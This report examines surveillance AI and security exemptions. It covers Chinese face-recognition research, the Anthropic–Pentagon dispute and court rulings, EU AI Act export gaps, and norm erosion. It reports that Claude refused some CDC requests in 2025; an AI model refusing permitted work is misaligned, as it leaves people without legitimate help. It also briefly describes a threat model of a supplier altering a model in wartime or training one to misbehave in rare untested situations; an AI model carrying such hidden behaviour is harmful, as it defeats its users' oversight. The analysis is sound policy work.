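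*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied demand that came from political unrest. Its data included 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. Local police bought more face recognition in the three months after an episode. Two years after winning its first police contract from an area with above-median unrest, a firm had produced about ten more programs, a rise of 48.6%, and was about three times as likely to have started exporting.

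Unrest and software might both be common in fast-growing cities without either causing the other, so the economists repeated the analysis using only the unrest that local weather predicted. Weather affects whether people go out to protest but has little effect on software firms. The link still held in this analysis, so it is probably causal. The 48.6% is not comparable with the earlier 20.2% because it covers all software and the whole benefit of a contract, including the money and the reputation, while the 20.2% covers only the benefit of getting more video.

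Neither paper measures the effect of an exemption. China had few limits on anyone's use of face recognition before 2021, so police there were not using a legal privilege that shops lacked. The papers show that police demand combined with police data leads to commercial products. An exemption would create the demand, but whether suppliers also get the data depends on other laws. In the EU, training shop software is not a law enforcement purpose, so police would need a separate legal basis under data protection law to give a supplier their footage for it, and would struggle to find one. The effect is therefore probably smaller in Europe than in China.

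### Tools designed around a ban

In May 2025, MIT Technology Review described Track, a tool from the American company Veritone that follows people through recorded video without using their faces. An officer can search by body size, hair, clothing, shoes or accessories, and the software assembles a timeline of where matching people appeared. About 400 customers were using it, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors began using it in August 2024. Veritone also sells ordinary face recognition.

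Suppose a man in a green jacket and a motorcycle helmet robs a shop in a city that bans police face recognition. Detectives collect footage from twenty cameras and use software to search it for green jackets. The software tracks the man to a railway station, and may also track several other people in green jackets. At the station he took off his helmet and paid for a ticket by card, so the card company can supply his name. The police have identified him without face recognition and, unless another law covers the software, without needing a warrant like the one Montana requires for a face search.

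City bans such as San Francisco's cover only technology that uses the face, so they do not apply to Track. The EU's ban on live identification probably would not apply either, even if Track worked on live video, because that ban concerns comparing a person's biometric data with a database. Clothing is not biometric data, though it is less clear whether body size is. European police would still have to follow data protection law, since footage of an identifiable person is personal data however the software sorts it.

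The evidence that bans influenced Track is unusually direct. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told the magazine that the company had designed the product to help find criminals where it was not allowed to track faces. Veritone has a commercial reason to say this, because the claim appeals to police forces that work under a ban. Computer scientists had been working for years on recognising people by clothing and build, which is useful whenever a face is hidden or too far away. Track would probably have existed anyway, but the bans gave Veritone a reason to sell it as a substitute for face recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that Track raises many of the same privacy concerns as face recognition.

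Governments redesign systems in the same way. The Italian government changed its stadium system after the data protection authority objected to measuring every spectator's face. The cameras now store images without measuring faces until an offence takes place. The objection very likely caused the change, since it came first and the change closely matches it.

Suppliers could design products around the wording of other rules in similar ways, but there is no evidence yet that they have. For example, the EU bans predicting crime "solely" from a person's profile, so a supplier could avoid the ban by also using the person's earlier convictions. A product that used both might have been designed to avoid the ban, or its designers might have found that convictions help predict crime.

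### One product or two

An intelligence service may buy a system that complies with the AI Act. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou therefore went too far when she argued in Verfassungsblog that suppliers to both the police and the intelligence services will have to develop at least two types of system, one that complies and one that does not. She also said that a security-only version may not be profitable, and a simple calculation suggests when that would be true.

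Suppose a supplier spends €2 million making its face-matching software comply with the Act so that it can sell it to police forces. A second version, without the required logging and human checks, would cost another €1 million to build and maintain, and would not recover the €2 million already spent. If the supplier has three intelligence services as customers, it will build the second version only if together they will pay at least €1 million more for it than for the police version, or about €333,000 each. A firm that sells only to intelligence services can avoid the €2 million altogether.

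Vogiatzoglou also points out that the Act's requirements are fairly basic, with many exceptions for police, so a supplier gains little by avoiding them. Projects with EU research funding must comply with EU law in any case.

Nobody can test this prediction yet, because the Act's main design requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. But there is evidence from the United States that two versions can pay when the security customer is large. Since March 2025 the AI company Anthropic has supplied national security agencies with Claude Gov, a separate set of models from its commercial Claude. The differences appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon:

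| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general restrictions | Fewer restrictions; allows foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |
| Live monitoring | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |

The buyer had a practical reason to want its own version. In 2025 the commercial model refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. But no American law had required the safeguards that Anthropic relaxed, so an exemption cannot have caused Anthropic to make a separate version. Claude Gov shows that a supplier will make a second version for a customer with a budget like the Pentagon's, but a small European country's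 intelligence service has much less to offer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### What secret buyers order

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) examines how intelligence agencies use AI, with the United Kingdom as its main example. The campaign group concludes that agencies appear to use AI to gather and sort vast amounts of public and private data. It thinks the tools can probably analyse people's sentiments, map their relationships, track and predict their movements and identify intelligence targets. The group had to infer this from leaked documents, vaguely worded procurement notices, policy papers and public speeches.

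In July 2025 the British government gave the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which invests in start-ups, another £330 million over four years for dual-use technology that may include AI. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had a contract to host data for the British intelligence agencies. American agencies have also received significant funding for computing power.

Privacy International says that the agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences", because even when the British government regulates AI, it exempts them from many of the rules. This is fair for AI rules, but other laws still apply to the agencies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, they need warrants to intercept communications or hold bulk data, and a judicial commissioner must approve those warrants. The warrant system mainly controls what data the agencies may obtain and for what purposes,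 so a commissioner can approve a request for travel records without knowing how often the software that searches them is wrong.

Secret purchasing could let a buyer order features that nobody outside can test or criticise. If a police force buys software that rates travellers as possible terrorists, a journalist may find the contract and a defence lawyer may challenge a result. If an intelligence service buys the same software, the supplier may be the only other party that knows its error rate, and the supplier wants to keep the contract. The feature may later reach ordinary customers, since dual-use start-ups are supposed to sell to them as well. In a similar case in the United States, the CIA's investment fund, In-Q-Tel, backed the mapping company Keyhole in 2003, and Google bought Keyhole a year later and turned its product into Google Earth.

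Privacy International has not shown that secrecy changed any product, and its wording ("appear to", "can likely") is suitably cautious. The Chinese studies were possible only because China publishes its procurement contracts, including some from national security units, and keeps a register of new software. No outsider could repeat them for British intelligence, whose contracts are mostly secret.

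### When a supplier refuses what the law allows

A supplier may still prohibit a use by contract when the law allows it. Anthropic tried to do this with the Pentagon. Its terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare".

American law does not clearly forbid autonomous weapons or AI-driven mass surveillance. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. An AI system could use such data to piece together the lives of millions of people, while an analyst working by hand could do so for only a few.

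In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

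The two sides disagreed about how reliable the technology was and who should decide how the military uses it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also wrote that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

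Hegseth said Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the restrictions.

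The Pentagon had a reasonable concern, since an army should not have to call a company in the middle of an operation, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But this is a reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easier. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, which weakens its case, because a restriction on something it would never do would hardly limit it. It could answer that the principle mattered more than the two uses, since a company that could set these terms could later set others.

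### The supply-chain label

On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and two days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

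A supply-chain risk normally means a supplier might sabotage equipment or hide something harmful in it. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The Pentagon's case rested largely on a four-page memorandum in which Michael argued that AI models can be manipulated and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He wrote that the risk had risen when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

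According to Anthropic's evidence, which went unanswered, the company cannot change a model, switch it off or see what users type once it has delivered the model to the Pentagon's systems. Any new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. The two restrictions were therefore contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

### Two courts, two answers

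Hegseth had used two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A procurement provision that Congress wrote in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other actions under review | Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | None |
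| Was Anthropic a risk in the legal sense? | No | Yes |
| Constitution | The government punished Anthropic for its speech and gave it no chance to respond first | Hegseth stayed within constitutional limits |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The difference between the laws explains part of the conflict. The 2010 provision concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the California court found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The 2018 act covers sabotage by any person, so the government can more easily use it against an American company.

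The courts also disagreed about the facts that mattered. In California, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin traced that distrust to the company's public criticism. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

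The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that the majority had accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a risk. Of the two judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas had worried at the May hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Neomi Rao had called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

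The unpredictability of AI models is a weak reason for excluding one supplier, because the models that replaced Claude are equally unpredictable. Influence through training is a better reason, since a company could in principle train a new model to behave badly in a rare situation that testing would miss. But every supplier could do that. The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depends on whether the government may treat a supplier's disagreement as evidence that it might commit sabotage. Lin's answer is more persuasive than the appeals court's, because the government had no evidence of any plan to interfere and had given the company a Top Secret clearance while the same restrictions were in force. The appeals court's view reflects a long tradition of leaving security judgments to the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department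 of War* records that when the court refused to suspend the label in April, it stressed that the country was in an active military conflict.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

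For now, the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, even though Anthropic won in California against the wider ban on its business with contractors. Other parts of the government kept working with the company. The National Security Agency, for example, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity in the spring.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, observed that the dispute could not take the same form in Europe. The AI Act excludes military uses, so it would not be the reason. A European supplier that objected to autonomous weapons would, like Anthropic, have to rely on its contract.

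### What other suppliers accepted

The dispute clearly changed what the Pentagon uses. By September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, and were introducing advanced models tuned for military use (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The label caused the move, because it led directly to the order to remove Claude. It is much harder to show that the label made other suppliers loosen their terms.

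In February, before Hegseth carried out his threat, the press reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth had ordered the clause into all AI contracts seven weeks earlier, so OpenAI might have accepted it even without the break. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

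OpenAI said its agreement protected the same principles. The excerpts it published allowed use for all lawful purposes, but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added language against domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memorandum, Amodei dismissed the agreement's technical safeguards as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the contract, but the two approaches did differ, because OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons would have changed with Pentagon policy and Anthropic's ban on autonomous killing would not.

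## How exemptions affect what is exported and copied

Suppose a company in Lyon writes software that scores residents by their debts, friends and minor offences, and recommends who should lose housing benefit. The EU AI Act bans such social scoring, so the company may not sell the software in France and French towns may not use it. A ministry outside the EU then asks the company for a price.

The Act lets the Lyon company sell the software abroad. It binds providers who place a system on the market or put it into service "in the Union", wherever they are established, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 2*. A company in Texas that sold the software in Lyon would therefore break the ban. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary of the guidelines on the bans, also describes the bans as limited to marketing, putting into service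 or use within the EU market.

Two arrangements could bring the sale back under the Act. If a bank in Paris bought the ministry's scores to vet immigrants who apply for loans, it would be using the system's output in the EU, which the Act covers. If the company ran the software in Lyon and sent the ministry only the scores, it would be a deployer located in the EU. It is less clear that the ban would apply in the second case, because the people scored and the decisions about them would all be abroad.

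The company can make this sale without relying on an exemption for the state, because the sale falls outside the Act's territorial scope. This would still be true if the EU repealed the national security exclusion.

### The proposal that Parliament lost

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. One amendment would have extended the law to EU-based providers who sell "AI systems referred to in Article 5 outside the Union". Article 5 contains the bans, so the amendment was meant to stop companies exporting systems they could not sell in the EU.

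The export proposal did not survive the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a paper of 24 November that prepared national ambassadors for the final talks, marks it "deleted" as the proposed compromise and gives no reason. Exports are not among the twelve topics the paper lists for the negotiators to settle, which include fines and the national security exception. Negotiators seem to have dropped the proposal as a minor item, whereas they fought at length over national security.

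The amendment would also have been hard to apply. The Act defines placing a system on the market as making it available on the EU market, so the new clause needed a matching definition. Article 5 bans practices, while the amendment concerned systems. The same face-matching software can scan a demonstration or check airport staff at a door, and the clause left unclear which use made it a system "referred to in Article 5".

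Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International called the refusal to cover exports a "flagrant double-standard" in the organisation's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*. He pointed out that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had supplied digital surveillance systems used in China's programmes against Uyghurs. Amnesty's 2020 research identified the companies as Morpho, now part of the French group Idemia, which had won a contract to supply face recognition to Shanghai's police; the Swedish firm Axis, which sold network cameras; and the Dutch firm Noldus, which sold software that reads facial expressions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act at risk as European Parliament may legitimize abusive technologies* names another Dutch company, TKH Security, whose cameras Amnesty found in public spaces and on police infrastructure in occupied East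 Jerusalem.

These sales are good evidence that European firms supply abusive police forces, but given the bans the EU adopted, the dropped amendment would probably not have stopped them. An ordinary camera is not a banned AI system. A firm may sell live face recognition to police inside the EU, since the ban covers only its use, and may sell them emotion recognition, since that ban covers only workplaces and schools. Parliament's list of bans was longer and would have covered more. Narrowing the bans therefore mattered to exports at least as much as dropping the export clause.

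The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which the EU allows, do not apply to exports either. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis with other campaign groups, objects that exported systems need not meet the technical and transparency requirements that protect people in the EU. The buyer may still receive much the same software. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument that AI suppliers can keep one model for every market and vary only the accompanying documents, because building the model is the expensive part. If that is right, a foreign police force would get the same face-matching software as a Belgian one but perhaps no record of how often it misidentifies people of different ethnic groups.

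### What export controls add

The EU controls some surveillance exports through a separate law, the dual-use regulation of 2021. It requires a licence for listed products, such as spyware and equipment that intercepts mobile phones. Face recognition is not on the list, but Article 5 of the regulation (not to be confused with Article 5 of the AI Act) contains a rule for unlisted "cyber-surveillance" products:

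1. The product must be specially designed for covert surveillance of people, by monitoring or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.
2. The national export authority may tell the exporter that the buyer intends, or may intend, to use it for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The exporter then needs a licence.
3. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

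This test depends on how the buyer will use the product, and the AI Act has no such test for exports. The test also has no exclusion for security customers. Selling a system to an intelligence service at home can put it outside the AI Act altogether, while export control is meant to catch sales to repressive intelligence services abroad.

The word "covert" weakens the export controls. In guidelines of October 2024, the European Commission said that ordinary cameras filming public spaces are not cyber-surveillance products. Face recognition that analyses stored video may be one, but only if its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. A supplier could easily argue that its system is not covert because the cameras are visible and marked by a sign. The Lyon company could also argue that its software works on tax and court records and does not monitor anyone's communications.

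| Product for a foreign government | Could the firm sell it inside the EU? | Does EU law restrict the export? |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring software | No | Not the AI Act, and probably not export control |
| Live face recognition for police | Yes, because the ban covers only use | Only if the authority treats it as covert cyber-surveillance |
| Emotion recognition for interrogations | Yes, as a high-risk system | Only if the authority treats it as covert cyber-surveillance |
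| Phone spyware | Yes, subject to national law | Yes, it needs a licence |

The first row is the oddest, because the only product in the table that the EU considers too harmful to sell within the EU is among the easiest to export.

Governments have rarely refused licences for products that need them. In 2017 the Dutch news site De Correspondent and its partners asked EU governments for their decisions on surveillance exports since 2014. Those that answered had granted 317 licences and refused 14, or about one application in 24. The figures predate the human rights test of 2021 and mainly concern interception and intrusion tools, so they are weak evidence of how authorities would treat face recognition. Exporters who expect a refusal may also not apply, so the figures may understate how many exports licensing prevents. The 2021 regulation requires the Commission to publish the number of applications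 for cyber-surveillance exports, their destinations and the decisions, which should eventually give a better picture.

The United States has mostly restricted trade with particular companies. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii, on its Entity List because of their role in repression in Xinjiang. In November 2021 it added the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. American firms need a licence to supply a listed company, which may slow its development, but the listing does not bar the company from selling its products in Africa or the Middle East. The department also considers human rights in many export licence decisions, and in July 2024 it proposed requiring licences to export face recognition systems designed for mass surveillance. Such a rule would come closer than anything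 in EU law to controlling the product itself.

### Who sells surveillance AI and who buys it

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) contains the best available data on these sales. Customs statistics have no category for AI, so the economists searched for individual deals. They confirmed 313 using the 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in that report and of the firms on a list of 2,878 surveillance AI companies from a financial database. Software picked out likely deals and people checked each one. In total, they found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing countries.

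China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. China also led in sales of "smart city" systems, which usually combine cameras with software for managing a city, with 158, followed by Germany with 124. The deals vary widely. Huawei sold a "safe city" system to Laos in 2015, Bosch of Germany equipped a bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao in 2018, and an Israeli supplier helped Brazil's federal police pursue drug smugglers in 2020. American companies announced deals with Kuwait, so firms do not always hide sales to governments that others criticise.

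China and the United States differ less in their total number of deals than in their lists of customers. Among the hundred largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57. The economists also compared these sales with trade in other advanced goods, such as robots and lasers, because a country that exports a lot of everything will also export a lot of surveillance AI. China's lead over other exporters was 47 percentage points larger in surveillance AI than in those goods.

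Mature democracies made more purchases on average than autocracies and weak democracies (18.2 against 8.5), largely because they are richer. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China (2.2 deals against 1.6) and much less from the United States (0.8 against 2.4). After allowing for income, distance and trade in other advanced goods, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to have sold surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, with a wide margin of error of roughly 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such bias.

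In autocracies and weak democracies, a large rise in political unrest (one standard deviation) also went with a rise of 7 to 10 percentage points in the chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal in the same year. The economists found no increase in the years before the unrest, and none in purchases from the United States, in other advanced goods or in mature democracies. Imports of Chinese arms followed a similar pattern. The economists take these results as a sign that unrest causes the purchases, which is plausible, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimates are barely distinguishable from zero. The data are yearly, so a deal in March could be matched with protests in October. The measure of unrest also counts news reports of threats, demands and investigations as well as protests.

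The most alarming result, on whether countries that import Chinese AI later become democratic, is also the least certain. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more than the median amount during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If imports made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear by chance about one time in nine. Beraja and colleagues present the imports and the decline in elections as two results of the same move towards political control, and they do not claim that the imports caused the decline.

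### Whether exemptions caused the exports

Exemptions in AI laws cannot explain these sales, because the sales came first. The data end in 2021, the year China's data law took effect, and the EU's bans followed in 2025.

Even if the absence of rules let the Chinese state buy freely, as an exemption would have, it cannot explain what separates China from other countries. Almost every country lacked such rules in those years, yet only 33 of the hundred largest economies exported surveillance AI.

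Demand at home is the best-supported explanation for these exports. The earlier study of political unrest found that Chinese firms that won police contracts in areas with more unrest were about three times as likely to start exporting. Subsidies are another possible explanation. China's government made leadership in AI a national goal and supported the industry generously, but the economists could not test whether it also subsidised sales to friendly autocracies. They did find that countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy the technology.

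Restraint by American firms explains little of the Chinese pattern. Three of the 23 American companies in the data adopted policies against some of these sales. IBM excluded certain regimes, Microsoft stopped selling to police departments and Google stopped selling to governments. The first of these policies dates from 2018, and the Chinese pattern existed before then, though it was weaker.

Governments with little domestic AI investment were more likely to buy from China, and those facing protests may want a product that Chinese police have already used to control them. A European or American export ban would not remove that demand, and Chinese firms could meet much of it. This is the strongest practical argument against export rules that only one group of countries adopts. The argument is weaker when a supplier's product has no close substitute, and it does not answer Amnesty's objection,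 which is about what European companies should be allowed to profit from.

Exemptions could matter more from now on. If the EU's bans are effective, security agencies will remain customers for systems that others cannot buy, and a firm might cover its development costs by selling to them and then export the systems. Researchers could test this by comparing European firms that sell to exempt agencies with similar firms that do not, before and after the bans took effect in February 2025. A faster rise in exports among the first group would suggest that the exemption helped them. Secret contracts will make that comparison difficult.

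### Security clauses in other countries' laws

Countries can also copy the wording of an exemption into their own laws. Several countries have written AI laws or bills since the EU began its own in 2021, and many of these laws and bills exclude defence or security work.

| Law or bill | Date | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission's proposal | April 2021 | Systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" |
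| EU, AI Act as adopted | June 2024 | Systems supplied, installed or used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever does the work |
| Brazil, Senate's bill | Passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Systems developed and used solely for national defence |
| South Korea, AI framework act | Passed in December 2024, in force since January 2026 | AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, as a presidential decree specifies |
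| Vietnam, AI law | Passed in December 2025, in force since March 2026 | Activities that serve only defence, security and cryptography |

All five clauses depend on an exclusive purpose, but their differences affect real cases. Suppose an intelligence service in each country buys software to find terrorists among airline passengers. The EU and South Korean clauses can exempt the software, though South Korea's government must first describe the exempt systems in a decree. Vietnam's clause would exempt it, and might also exempt some ordinary police work because its wording is "security" rather than "national security". Brazil's clause would not exempt it unless the service could present its work as national defence.

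Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU up to 30 July 2026. They report that carve-outs comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample", but they did not count them. They excluded defence and national security from their data because governments often do not publish the documents that regulate those fields, so a researcher cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist.

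Their finding suggests that such clauses are common, but it does not measure how far the EU's text has spread. The sample includes France and Germany, which share the EU's clause because the AI Act applies to them directly. The researchers also chose the countries for their variety and warn against generalising. An exemption matters only where there is a duty to be exempt from. They found binding, economy-wide duties on providers of general-purpose AI only in the EU and South Korea, while most of the other provisions were guidance, strategies or bills. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes Japan's 2025 AI law, for example, as relying on guidance and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. A security exclusion from such a law would exempt an agency from very little.

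### Copying or arriving at the same clause

Amnesty International and its allies blame the EU for setting a "worrying precedent regionally and globally", and give the Council of Europe's AI convention as the example. The timing is consistent with that claim, but the same EU governments took part in both negotiations and wanted the same exemptions in each, so the similarity is better explained by their shared position than by one law influencing the other.

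Governments elsewhere had reasons to write the clause without copying the EU. Security exclusions are much older than AI law. The EU's 1995 data protection directive left out public security, defence and state security, and South Korea's data protection law has its own exemption for national security information. Brazil's 2018 data law excludes data handling done solely for public security, national defence, state security or criminal investigation, so officials drafting an AI law there had a domestic model. Vietnam's reference to cryptography also suggests a domestic source, because Vietnamese laws often name defence, security and cryptography together and the EU's clause does not mention cryptography.

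The EU justifies its clause mainly by arguing that its treaties leave national security to the member states. This argument does not apply in South Korea, which has no such division of powers, so its legislators must have had other reasons, such as secrecy and defence ministries' usual wish to regulate themselves.

Similar wording is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. The Brazilian and South Korean clauses both refer to AI "developed and used" for a purpose, which is closer to the Commission's 2021 proposal than to the final Act. Their drafters may have worked from the early EU text, or this may be the obvious way to write such a clause. Translation can also make two clauses look more alike than they are, for example when a translator chooses "exclusively" over "solely".

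The evidence that Brazil borrowed from the EU is stronger for the exceptions that let police use a banned technology. Brazil's Senate bill bans live biometric identification in public places but allows it in several cases, including the search for victims and missing people and a serious, imminent threat to life. Those cases closely follow the EU's list, and Brazil's older data law has nothing similar. The bill's exceptions are wider than the EU's, because it would let police use the technology on someone caught committing a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years. The EU requires a listed offence with a maximum of at least four.

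Chile is a clear case of a country borrowing a whole law. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's text was closely modelled on the EU's Act. However, universities, companies and campaigners all opposed it at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Other countries have borrowed selectively. Schwab and colleagues found that many had taken up the EU's idea of high-risk uses, but none had adopted its category for general-purpose models by name. A government that borrows selectively may well copy the security exclusion, but this needs evidence in each case.

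Four kinds of evidence would help to show it:

- **Drafting records.** The EU's own history contains a good example. The Council of the European Union openly stated in November 2023 that its new wording on member states' powers took elements from the Data Act, another EU law. A ministry's comparison of foreign laws would serve as well.
- **Phrases with no local purpose.** The words "regardless of the type of entity" answer an EU court judgment about private telecoms companies. If they appeared in the law of a country that had never had that dispute, its drafters very probably took them from the EU.
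- **Changes that follow the EU's changes.** The EU moved from a military exclusion in 2021 to one that also covered national security. A foreign bill that made the same move shortly after June 2024 would be suggestive, and more so if nothing at home explained it.
- **Earlier clauses at home.** If a country's new clause matches its own data law more closely than it matches the AI Act, independent drafting is the simpler explanation.

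The EU can also influence a clause without supplying its wording. A minister who already wants to exempt the intelligence services can tell parliament that even the EU, with the strictest AI law in the world, does the same. Comparing the texts of the laws would not reveal this influence, and only records of parliamentary debates could. It may be the most common kind of influence, because any government can easily make the argument.

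## How to judge whether a red line still holds

When a minister defends his country's security exemption by pointing to the EU's, he may be weakening the EU's bans or only using a convenient argument. Governments often break international rules without destroying them, but a rule can also lose its force while its text stays the same. Political scientists who study norms have developed tests for whether a rule is losing its force, mostly from disputes over torture, whaling and war crimes.

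### Disputing a case and disputing the rule

In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) distinguish disputes about a norm's application from disputes about its validity. When governments dispute its application, they accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a case or what it requires there. When a government disputes its validity, it denies that the norm should bind states at all.

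Suppose police scan the faces at a demonstration. If the interior minister says they were looking for a terrorist, he is disputing how the ban on such scans applies, but if he says every state is entitled to know who is on its streets, he is disputing whether the ban is valid.

Disputes about how a norm applies usually do not weaken it and may strengthen it, because no drafter can foresee every case. In 2008, for example, Myanmar's military rulers rejected foreign help after a cyclone. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to invoke the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Other governments refused, and the episode clarified that the principle does not normally cover natural disasters.

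A dispute about whether a red line is valid is more dangerous to it than a dispute about how it applies. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm to be eroding when violations become widespread and other states no longer call them violations. A later book on six disputes, *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023), found that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims. Norms tend to stay robust when the dispute is about application, unless it becomes permanent.

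Disputes over how a rule applies are hard to separate from disputes over whether it is valid, because a government that wants to abandon a rule has good reason to pretend that it only disputes a detail. In *Contestation from within*, Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024) warn that arguments about application can conceal a challenge to the norm itself or gradually weaken it. In their study of the duty to prosecute war crimes, they treated any attempt to exempt a whole group of people as a challenge to the norm's validity.

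On that approach, the EU's exceptions and its exclusion look quite different. An exception for finding an abducted child applies to a specific situation and leaves the ban on live identification in place. The national security exclusion exempts a whole category of work, which is closer to a rule that the ban does not bind the state. The case is unclear, though, because the legislators argued that security is the member states' responsibility, not that intelligence services may scan whomever they like.

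### Four signs of a robust norm

In 2019 Deitelhoff and Zimmermann proposed four signs that a norm is robust, which Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, summarise:

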